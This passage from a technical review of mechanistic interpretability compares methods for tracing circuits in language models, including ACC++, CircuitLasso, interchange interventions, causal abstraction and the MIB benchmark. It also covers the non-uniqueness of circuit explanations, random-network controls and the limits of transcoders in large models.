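In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers studied attention heads that pick out items of a requested category from a list. Each of five categories, such as fruits and vehicles, took up one dimension. The researchers swapped these five dimensions of the keys between an item of the requested category and another item. This shifted attention towards the other item much more than swapping five random dimensions did. Some attention stayed on the original item, so the heads must also use other information.

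They found two signals in attention heads that answer questions such as "Which box is the jam in?" One has two or three dimensions and encodes the order in which the objects appeared, and the other has nine or ten and encodes the object itself. Swapping either signal moved some of the attention to a different box, and swapping both moved most of it.

These are interventions on the original model, but they measure where the head attends rather than the model's output. The method also finds only properties that researchers think of in advance.

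### ACC++

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, propose a method called ACC++ that needs neither learned features nor a property chosen in advance. It splits a head's query-key matrix into pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key, each with a strength. The worked example with a score of 4 has this form, with strengths of 0.5 and 1. For a head that attends from one token to another, the method then works as follows:

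1. Split the residual stream at the query into the contributions of earlier components, and split each contribution along the query directions. Each combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
2. Rank the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight, including the competition from other positions.
3. Remove candidates from the top of the list, recalculating the attention weight each time, until it falls below a threshold. The removed candidates become edges of the circuit.
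4. Do the same for the key side, and repeat the procedure for the earlier heads that sent the signals.

One run of the model provides all the numbers. On the IOI task in Gemma-2 2B, the resulting graphs had 215 edges on average, compared with 7,086 for an earlier version of the method. In GPT-2 small, the number of edges fell from 639 to 154.

Removing signals cumulatively helps with redundancy. If either of two signals is enough to hold the head's attention, ACC++ has to remove both, so both appear in the graph. But the procedure can miss signals that add up. In the worked example with a rival score of 2, removing the first key feature cuts the attention to 27%. With a threshold of 30%, the procedure would stop before listing the second feature, even though that feature contributed a quarter of the score. Some of the components that the method leaves out are probably spurious, as Franco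 and colleagues suggest, but others may just be smaller contributors.

The researchers removed a signal in a calculation for one head, holding the rest of the network fixed. This shows that the signal affects that head's attention, but not that it affects the model's answer. They also removed sets of signals during runs on the IOI task, which often affected the model's performance.

ACC++ found that name mover head 9.9 in GPT-2's IOI circuit received different signals depending on which name came first, a difference that patching whole heads can easily hide. When the correct name came second, as in "Jack and Kelly … Jack gave a basketball to", several heads marked "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. When the correct name came first, the signals were more general cues about parallel structure. A language model generated these descriptions. In a test against random text, 63% of the descriptions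 for GPT-2 did better than chance, but only 31% of those for Gemma-2 2B did.

Franco and colleagues also traced the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2 2B. In their graph, a head in layer 18 attends from the last word to "Dallas" and moves "Austin" to the end, with no separate "Texas" step. This doesn't contradict the account of Haiku, which is a different model. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to send a signal, so it could miss a "Texas" step inside one. Attribution graphs with transcoders are better suited to checking for one.

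Contrastive covariance is the better choice for someone with a specific idea about what a head looks for, because it tests the idea by changing the keys in the original model. ACC++ is more useful for finding candidate signals on a new prompt.

### Edges fitted from recorded activations

Researchers can also draw edges without following the network's computation at all. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, published in June, record activations on many inputs and predict each later component from the earlier ones. Their method, CircuitLasso, chooses weights that minimise

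squared prediction error + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the weights)

The second term pushes most weights to zero, and the rest become edges. Each edge points from an earlier layer to a later one because information flows that way through the network.

In the two-neuron network where y = h1, this method can't distinguish the neurons, because the penalty is the same however the weight is divided between them. An edge computed from the network does distinguish them, because h2's weight is 0.

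CircuitLasso nevertheless does well on a benchmark of small transformers with known circuits. Across 17 tasks, its circuits differed from the true ones by 3.16 edges on average, compared with 2.98 for EAP-IG, the gradient method that averages slopes between two inputs. CircuitLasso took 16 seconds per task, and EAP-IG took 49. These tests used the networks' own components rather than SAE features, which are far more numerous, often occur together, and have no known true circuit to compare against.

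Yin and colleagues built an SAE circuit for GPT-2 small from sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, and they report that some of its edges are dubious. One edge links a feature for "hunger/thirst" in layer 11 to a feature for words ending in "-self" in layer 12. They call it spurious and attribute it to sentences in the data where the two occur together. They also warn against reading the weights as exact causal effects.

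Another edge runs from a feature for eating in layer 8 to the "hunger/thirst" feature in layer 9. They describe it as anti-causal, since people usually get hungry before they eat. But the order of events in the world isn't evidence about the order of computation in the network. A word about eating could easily activate a feature for hunger. For the same reason, the fact that hunger makes people eat doesn't make an edge from "hunger" to "eat" more likely to be real.

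Computed edges also depend partly on statistics, since transcoders learn their features from recorded activations. When Ameisen and colleagues examined the weights between features without reference to a prompt, they found many strong connections between features that were never active together in their data. They filtered these out using records of which features occur together.

Fitted edges take little compute to produce and are best used as a list of candidates to test. To test the "-self" edge, a researcher could suppress the "hunger/thirst" feature in layer 11, let layer 12 recompute, and see whether the "-self" feature changes.

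## Checking that the account is right

Suppressing the "hunger/thirst" feature would test only one edge. A full account of an output includes many claims about which parts matter, what they represent and how they combine. It could pass a separate test for every edge and still be wrong, for example if a quite different account that passes the same tests is the correct one. Researchers therefore treat the whole account as a hypothesis and try to disprove it.

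### Matching under intervention

Suppose a network adds three numbers a, b and c, and someone proposes that it first computes s = a + b, stores s in one intermediate component, and then adds c. This hypothesis predicts the right output for every input, but so does any other way of adding three numbers. Correct outputs are therefore no evidence that the network computes s.

We can test the claim about s with an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with an exact prediction of the new output. If we replace the component's activation on a "base" input with its activation on a "source" input, the output should be the source's a + b plus the base's c. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), the output should change from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12.

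| What the component really holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 13 |
| a | 9 | 9 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 16 |
| nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

Ablating the component would distinguish the last row from the others but wouldn't show which sum the component holds. One interchange isn't enough either, because a component holding b + c also gives 12 with the first source. Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of pairs for which the network's output matches the prediction.

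The theory behind this test is causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. The definition requires a translation from the network's states to the algorithm's variables such that, for every permitted intervention,

translation of (the network's run with the intervention) = the algorithm's run with the translated intervention

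*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) points out that this agreement alone does not show where in the network each variable is. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, assigns each variable its own group of neurons, with no overlap between groups.

Trained networks rarely keep their variables in separate neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that takes two pairs of objects and answers "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers couldn't match the algorithm's variables to groups of neurons, but they could match them to directions after rotating the layer's activations.

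Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such rotations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in a transformed basis. DAS adjusts the rotation by gradient descent until swapping the chosen coordinates produces the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Because DAS trains the rotation directly for high interchange accuracy, only the accuracy on new pairs counts as evidence.

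Even a perfect score on new pairs can mislead. Suppose the adding network has two neurons, u = a + b + c and v = a + b − c, and outputs u. Neither neuron equals a + b, and v has no effect on the output. But a rotation (with some rescaling) gives the coordinates (u + v)/2 = a + b and (u − v)/2 = c. On the base (1, 2, 3), u is 6 and v is 0, so both coordinates are 3. If we replace the first coordinate with 9 from the source and convert back, u becomes 9 + 3 = 12 and v becomes 9 − 3 = 6. The output is 12, as predicted, and the prediction is correct for every other pair of inputs too.

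The hypothesis passes every interchange test, even though the network never adds a and b as a separate step. To catch the problem, a researcher has to change u and v one at a time and notice that half of the supposed variable is in a neuron that doesn't affect the output. Geiger and colleagues discuss a logic circuit with a similar structure. They accept that the circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but say that this doesn't necessarily make the algorithm a good explanation.

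### Counting the accounts that fit

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if data could, in principle, determine its value uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable. They used networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation.

Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, using two hidden layers of three neurons. They searched for explanations in two ways:

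- **Circuit first.** They deleted neurons and connections in every combination, kept each subnetwork that still computed XOR perfectly on its own, and looked for logic gates that fit its neurons' activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 accounts.
- **Algorithm first.** They took two logical formulas for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that matched the formulas' intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each formula.

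The first number exaggerates the problem somewhat. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when either is on, and 2 when both are on. It looks like an OR gate with a threshold of 0.5 and an AND gate with a threshold of 1.5. The neuron is counting its inputs, and the two interpretations conflict only because the method allows only yes-or-no labels. The search also counts two circuits as different if one contains an extra connection that has no effect. The 159 matches are more worrying because they passed a causal test.

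When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

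Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of accounts, though the decline stopped being statistically significant after four gates. This offers some hope for language models, which have to use the same components for many tasks. But nobody has shown that this reduction is large enough to outweigh the effect of model size.

Choosing the simplest account does not solve the problem, because two accounts can be equally simple. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example using a network like the OR network, where h1 or h2 alone is enough to switch the output on. If the only test is whether a circuit works with everything else set to 0, then {h1}, {h2} and {h1, h2} all pass. The two smallest circuits, {h1} and {h2}, are symmetric, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer either one.

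Another intervention can separate the candidates. If a researcher sets h1 to 1 when the input is 0, the output becomes 1. The circuit {h2} fails this test because it leaves out h1 and therefore predicts 0. The circuit {h1} fails the same test applied to h2, and only {h1, h2} passes both. When at least one candidate is exactly right, adding tests can only shrink the set of perfect accounts. In a large network, though, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

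### Two circuits with almost nothing in common

The same problem occurs in language models. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for alternative circuits for the IOI task in GPT-2. Their method learns which connections to keep and sets the rest to zero. It favors circuits that can do the task on their own, have few connections, and whose removal leaves the rest of the model unable to do the task. After finding one circuit, it searches again with a penalty for reusing that circuit's connections.

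Circuit A has 1,158 of the roughly 32,500 connections, and circuit B has 1,289. Both rank the right name above the wrong one on 100% of the sentences, but they share only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections that appear in either circuit. The researchers call this overlap close to chance, but two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 connections. As the researchers collected 20 such circuits, the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking. They also found a circuit with three connections, and could still find good circuits after banning any one of the three.

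Chen and colleagues conclude that many distinct mechanisms for the task coexist in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over only after damage. One of their own results casts doubt on this. When they removed only A, accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing between the two names, even though 1,193 of B's 1,289 connections remained. If B were an independent route in the intact model, one would expect it to keep working without A. Either the 96 connections it shares with A are crucial, or B works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

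A search over so many subsets may also assemble a mechanism that the model does not normally use. The accuracy measure makes this easier because it depends only on which name scores higher, not on whether the circuit reproduces the model's logit difference. Running the same search on a GPT-2 with random weights would show how much of the result comes from the search itself.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied copying, where a model should follow "A B C" with "D" if "A B C D" appeared earlier in the text. They filled the sequences with tokens from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or with a mixture as a control. They found circuits with ACDC, an automatic method that removes connections whose loss has little effect. They ran it three times for each of the five conditions on each of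 five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

The circuits for different frequency bands looked more specialised than they were. Much of the variation between them was noise from the extraction, since repeated runs on the same band also returned different circuits. The circuits for rare tokens were larger, but connections found only for one band also improved performance on the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions showed that the models' internal representations were interchangeable between bands.

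A null result like this could mean that the tests are too weak to detect a real difference. To check, the researchers trained small transformers on a task where one cue calls for copying from the prompt and another calls for an answer memorised in training. In six of these models, where ablations had already confirmed that the two rules used different components, the same tests detected the difference. For the frequency bands, the tests could reliably detect an accuracy advantage of about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They did not cover differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

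The two papers, which share an author (Jingcheng Niu), agree that a list of connections is not unique, so neither supports speaking of "the" circuit for a task. They differ on whether different lists mean different mechanisms. The second paper has better evidence on this, because it reports tests of what the circuits compute, while the first mainly compares which connections they contain. Both results could be right, though, since they concern different tasks and models, and only Chen and colleagues deliberately looked for circuits that differ from each other. One could settle this for IOI by checking whether A and B both carry the same intermediate variable, such as which name occurs twice, and whether its value can be swapped between them.

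Bayat Makou and colleagues also found a flaw in how researchers commonly score circuits. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, even those that the discovery method rejected. This raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A published score can therefore be for a much larger circuit than the one in the diagram.

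### Mappings that can fit anything

DAS uses only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the mapping between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm for a task fits almost any network that solves the task.

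The theorem assumes that inputs come from a countable set, such as texts, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables. A stronger assumption is that each layer gives every input a different set of activations, so a flexible mapping can identify the input and look up the value the algorithm would compute. Another is that every output can be produced by setting any one layer's activations, so the mapping can choose activations that later layers will turn into whatever output the algorithm predicts. The fit can therefore come entirely from the mapping, and it isn't evidence of how the network solves the task.

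Sutter and colleagues then trained such mappings. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, rotations gave much lower accuracy in a small network's third layer than in its earlier layers, which seems to show where the network keeps its variables. With flexible mappings, the difference disappeared. On the IOI task, they tested an algorithm with one internal variable, which records which of the two names appears again as the giver. Flexible mappings reached 100% interchange accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. This result goes beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task.

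One could respond by allowing only linear mappings. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, with 410 million parameters, linear mappings came close to a perfect fit only late in training, roughly as the model's performance improved. They find this suggestive but say they cannot formally justify preferring linear mappings. The linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have learned part of the task too. In the network with neurons u and v, a linear mapping can also fit perfectly for the wrong reason.

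Geiger and colleagues reply that a mapping that lets people control a network does show that it implements the algorithm, at least minimally. A good explanation must also predict what the network will do in new cases. For example, if a model compares prices with a general algorithm, the account should still hold when the prices are in Turkish lira instead of dollars. They cite work by Jing Huang and others in which linearly located variables helped predict how a model would behave in cases like this.

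Sutter and colleagues' results support this reply. When they tested their flexible mappings on sentences with names absent from training, the interchange accuracy was low. Testing on new kinds of input is therefore a better safeguard than requiring linearity, since it doesn't depend on a disputed theory of how networks store information. The check for idle neurons is still needed, because the false account of u and v holds for all numbers.

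### Networks with nothing to find

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found active regions in the salmon's brain because it ran many comparisons without correcting for those that would look significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar results for neural networks. Probes can read grammatical information from random networks, and Méloux and colleagues also found circuits and interpretations in such networks. Saliency maps, the sparse autoencoders trained on random transformers and the flexible mappings above are further examples.

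The remedy it proposes is to run the whole method again on randomised copies of the network and compare the scores. The p-value, the probability of a score at least this high if the finding is no better than what random networks give, is then

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual cut-off of 0.05.

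The paper applies this test to three sets of probes, using 100 randomised networks for each. In the first, probes on the language model BERT predicted whether a film review was positive. Every layer did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. In the second, probes predicted parts of speech, and only the middle layers did better than the random networks.

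Unlike a dead salmon's brain, these random networks contain information about the input. A random layer scrambles its input but preserves much of the information in it, so a probe can still detect that a review contains the word "awful". A probe's success therefore doesn't show that the trained layers computed the information it detects.

In the third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. This time the researchers kept the trained word vectors at the model's input and randomised only the layers above. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45. This fell to about 0.38 by the last layer of the randomised model, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The difference was highly significant, so the trained layers add something, but most of what the probes found was already in the word vectors.

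Beating random networks is a weak test, as the paper says. It shows that a finding depends on training, but not that the interpretation is correct. Choosing a comparison is also harder for circuits than for probes, because a random language model has no sensible behaviour for a circuit to reproduce. A partly trained copy, or a model with only one layer randomised, would often be more informative.

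More broadly, the paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, like the effect of a drug in a trial. Researchers would state in advance which questions the account should answer (including what happens under which interventions), what kinds of account they will consider, and how they will measure error. They would then report the remaining error, how much the result varies with the sample and the random seed, and every account that fits equally well. For the OR network, a researcher who had tested only stand-alone circuits should report that either h1 or h2 alone suffices, instead of picking one.

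This seems right for claims that researchers present as established, and much of it takes little compute, since shuffling labels or resampling saved activations doesn't require retraining the model. The requirement would burden exploratory work, which the paper exempts. But nobody can list every account that fits a large model, so in practice a report can include only the rivals that someone has looked for.

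### Networks with a known answer

To test whether a method finds a network's actual mechanism, researchers need a network whose mechanism they already know. Tracr, a compiler from 2023, turns a human-written program into the weights of a transformer, so every step has a known location. Its networks are much tidier than trained ones, which makes them an easy test. InterpBench, from 2024, provides networks that researchers trained to follow a known circuit, so their weights look more like those of ordinary trained networks.

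In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a network of this second kind for the IOI task and included it in a larger benchmark. They scored each method's ranking of connections by the probability that a randomly chosen true connection ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

The rest of MIB uses four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, whose true circuits nobody knows. The tasks are IOI, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at many circuit sizes, and MIB's main score for circuits is the average distance between these values and 1, so 0 is best.

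*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) contains the latest full table, from a competition in which eight new methods entered the circuit track. Among the entrants, Nikankin and colleagues discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples, and Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths through the model instead of single connections. EAP and EAP-IG are the gradient-based estimates of patching.

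| Method | Known circuit (1 is best) | IOI, GPT-2 (0 is best) | IOI, Qwen-2.5 (0 is best) | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 (0 is best) | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| EAP, replacing with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| EAP, replacing with contrast values | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
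| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | – | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | – |
| Brunello and colleagues | – | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.54 | – |

The best methods have little room left to improve on IOI and arithmetic, but they do worse on the science questions, where a circuit has to cover many different facts. A method's performance can also vary between models. Brunello and colleagues' method is among the best on GPT-2 but not much better than a random ranking on Qwen.

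A method can apparently find circuits that behave like the model without being especially good at finding the right connections, so relying on faithfulness alone is risky. EAP with averages has much worse faithfulness scores on IOI than EAP-IG with blended inputs, yet it ranks the true connections better (0.78 against 0.71 in the first column). Even the best method gets about one in five comparisons between a true and a false connection wrong. These results come from a single network, and the order of the methods could easily change on others.

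MIB's second score is the average faithfulness itself, and higher is better. A combination of several methods by Mondorf and colleagues scored 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2. A value above 1 means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, because it leaves out heads that weaken this preference. Such a circuit is useful for finding the parts that help with a task, but it doesn't accurately describe how the model behaves. Neither score measures necessity, but the later runs of JuntaLearner on MIB added a measure of it.

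The other half of MIB uses interchange interventions to test methods that locate a variable, such as the position of the correct answer. DAS did best, and SAE features did no better than the plain coordinates of the activations. Mueller and colleagues call these coordinates neurons, but they are not the MLP neurons that Arora and colleagues tested.

In the competition, mappings with non-linear steps improved on earlier results. Given the findings on flexible mappings, these gains might be spurious. MIB's private test set for IOI offers some protection because it contains names and objects that do not appear in the public data. Running the same mappings on a model with random weights would be a further check.

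Chen and colleagues object that both kinds of benchmark assume a single right circuit. A network built around one circuit could contain others that work equally well, and the benchmark would count their connections as errors. The objection has some force against scores that count matching connections. But the builders of these networks know which algorithm they put in, so a method that returns a different algorithm has failed.

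### A checklist for reading a published account

According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, many published circuits do not pass strict tests of both sufficiency and necessity. A reader can check most of the following from the paper itself:

1. **Prediction.** Did the researchers say in advance what the new output would be after each intervention, or only that it would change?
2. **New inputs.** Does the account hold for names, wordings or topics that played no part in finding it?
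3. **Rivals.** Did they repeat the search with other random seeds, samples and contrast inputs, and report what stayed the same? Did they look for a different account that fits as well?
4. **Scoring.** Does the score belong to exactly the connections in the diagram, with everything else replaced?
5. **Mapping.** If they learned a direction or a mapping, how flexible was it, and does the output depend on every part of it?
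6. **Random control.** What does the same procedure return for a network with random or partly trained weights?
7. **Known answer.** Has the method recovered a mechanism that someone built into a network on purpose?

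## What goes wrong in large generative models

Researchers developed most of these checks on small models or on tasks with one-word answers. The models people use every day are much larger and write answers of hundreds or thousands of words. Some methods carry over to these models with little trouble, but others fail for several unrelated reasons.

### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the methods of the time on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They studied how it picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice exam question. The largest version answered 68% of the questions correctly, but versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters managed only 25% and 26%, about the same as guessing, so they could not be used to study this behaviour.

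Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers. The researchers calculated each one's direct contribution to the logit of the right letter, relative to the average logit of the four letters. Of these, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers supplied 80% of the positive contributions. When the researchers replaced the activations of all 45 with those from a question with a different right answer, the model gave that answer almost as well as it normally would. Finding the important components was manageable even at this size because the model had only 5,200 components to check.

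It was harder to explain what the components do. Some of the heads attend to the right letter and copy it to the output. On ordinary questions, their queries and keys needed only three dimensions, which seemed to represent a position in a list, such as "second item". But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this explanation accounted for only part of the heads' behaviour.

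They also didn't explain how Chinchilla determines which answer is right. Two years later, Kamath and colleagues found that such heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku attend to a "correct answer" feature, but they couldn't trace what activated it either.

### The number of possible interactions

Going from components to features makes the list of pairs much longer. A sparse autoencoder or transcoder learns a set of features called a dictionary. A dictionary of n features contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so one million features form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs. Testing a thousand pairs per second would take almost 16 years. But if 100 features are active on a token, about the number Ameisen and colleagues report, only 4,950 pairs can interact there.

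| Features considered | Number | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active on one token | 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| Active on a 20-token prompt | 2,000 | 2 million | 1.3 billion |
| Active on a 1,000-token text | 100,000 | 5 billion | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Whole dictionary | 1 million | 5 × 10¹¹ | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ |

(The middle rows count a feature once for each position where it is active.) These numbers are a major reason researchers build attribution graphs for single prompts instead of describing how a model works in general.

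An account of one prompt may not apply to another, even if the model gives the same output. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the model uses the word, and larger transcoders made the features even more specific. A researcher therefore has to decide which features count as equivalent before saying that two prompts share a mechanism.

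Limiting the analysis to active features also leaves out features that matter because something has switched them off. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default when someone asks a question, and features for familiar people and known answers suppress them. Explaining why the model made up an answer requires knowing what suppressed the "can't answer" features, but inactive features don't appear in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found these inactive features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin", which works only if someone already suspects what to compare.

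General accounts are more feasible for a narrow subject. For two-digit addition, Ameisen and colleagues kept only features active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems, and most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" feed features for answers that end in 5. In their 18-layer research model, 2,931 features were prominent on such problems. These form 4.3 million pairs. That is still a lot to examine, but it is about a hundred thousand times fewer than in a dictionary of one million features.

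### What the replacement model misses

Anything the transcoder fails to capture appears in the graph as error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of the graph this affects. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features or tokens instead of error nodes, weighted toward nodes with more influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt without passing through an error node.

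| Transcoder for the 18-layer model | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer, 10 million features | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate for each layer, 10 million features | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The replacement scores are lower because errors compound. If error nodes supply 20% of every node's input, one can trace 80% of the influence back one step, 64% back two steps and only 41% back four. Separate transcoders produce longer paths, so their replacement score is much lower even though their completeness is almost the same.

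Smaller models give better scores. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which introduces a library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Its transcoders still left 20 to 30% of the variance unexplained, so a high graph score doesn't mean the transcoder is accurate.

Error nodes are most common on unusual inputs, which are often the ones that most need explaining. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a request with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused. Almost every node at the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't find out what had activated the refusal features.

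It's also hard to interpret the absence of a feature. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku often chooses a rhyming word before it starts a line of verse. Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and changing them changed the end of the next line. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, either the model didn't plan or the transcoder had no feature for the word, and the graph can't show which.

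Larger dictionaries reduce the reconstruction error, but they don't make the replacement model respond to interventions more like the original. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both models in the same way and found that the directions of the effects agreed slightly less when the dictionaries were larger. The sizes of the effects could differ enormously after several layers, and this difference also grew with dictionary size. The researchers suspect this happens because the frozen normalisation can no longer limit the size of a perturbation.

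A transcoder can also become outdated when its model changes. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited a single fact in a model's weights and kept using the original transcoder. On prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score fell by about 0.3 (the median over 20 trials) and completeness by about 0.06. On prompts about related but unedited facts, neither changed much. *Circuit-Diff* attributes the gap between the scores to error nodes absorbing what the transcoder no longer captures. Part of the gap arises because small losses at every step add up along a path. Training the transcoder further on general text from the edited model did not restore the replacement score.

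Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though this estimate is subjective and depends on which prompts they chose. Their published examples come from that quarter, and they say that even these cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The share is probably higher now that Kamath and colleagues can explain some attention patterns, because frozen attention had made many graphs useless. But their method only approximates the edges through the MLP layers. They first tried adding learned features for the attention layers, which kept the edges linear, but errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs, so they switched to autoencoders on the residual stream.

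### Interference weights

Transcoder features have fixed connection weights, so it might be possible to work out the model's general mechanisms from the weights, without prompts. The main obstacle is interference. The weight between two features depends on the overlap between the direction one feature adds to the residual stream and the direction that activates the other. When there are more features than dimensions, some of these overlaps can't be zero.

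In the earlier example of three features in two dimensions, the directions of A and B overlap by −0.5, so A has a weight of −0.5 to anything that B's direction activates. If A and B never occur together in real text, this weight does no harm, so training does not push it toward zero. Someone who sees only the weights may conclude that A suppresses B.

In August 2026, Turner and colleagues published a study of such weights in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. They chose a small model so that they could measure individual weights accurately. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features, plus an error term, and wrote out the direct connections between tokens, positions, features and output logits. This gave 331 million weights, over 100 times the original model's parameter count.

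They measure each weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's output probabilities would change without it. For a weight w from a source with activation s to the logit of a token with probability p, the formula is

effectiveness = ½ · w² · average of (s² · p · (1 − p))

If w is 2 and s is 1, the effect is 0.5 for a token with a probability of 0.5, but only about 0.002 for a token with a probability of 0.001. A large weight can therefore have little effect if its target is never a plausible next word when its source is active.

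Effectiveness does not show whether the change improves the predictions, so there is a second measure:

helpfulness = average loss without the weight − average loss with the weight

A positive value means that the weight helps, and a negative value means that it makes the predictions worse.

In one example, the input is "ACETYLCHOLIN" and the model should predict "E". The strongest weight from the last token, "IN", goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight is harmful, but about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness, the top two targets were "T" and "E", both plausible after "IN" in capital letters.

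The highest-scoring token is different on each of the model's three routes to the output: "Mrs" on the direct route from the input token, "ely" on the attention route and "ATION" on the MLP route. The model predicts "E" because "E" scores fairly well on all three. An explanation based on the strongest connection in each route would be completely wrong.

Across the model, almost all of the most effective weights were helpful, and the top ones were at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight of the same type. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful. The researchers then removed weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The complete model has a loss of 3.38 on this text.

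| Weights kept | Number | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.07 |

Many weights are thus easy to remove, but far too many remain to examine. In a random sample, nearly half of all weights were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights supply 90% of the benefit, but that is still 8 million weights for a one-layer model. They think a better choice of units would help more than better filtering, and they say their measures don't scale well to the largest models.

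The model saw only about 98 million tokens, and its loss was still falling when training stopped. Some of the useless weights might have disappeared with more training. The helpfulness measure also removes only one weight at a time, so if two weights can each compensate for the loss of the other, both could look useless.

An interference weight is still a cause, however. The connection from "IN" to "utions" slightly raises the probability of "utions". A description of what the model has learned can omit it, but explaining a strange mistake may require including weights that are harmful on average.

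Ameisen and colleagues filtered by co-occurrence in larger models, which takes less computation but misses suppression. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, and the filter discards an important connection. The "can't answer" features are an example. To avoid this, Turner and colleagues recalculate whether a feature would have been active without the weight.

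### Explaining thousands of tokens

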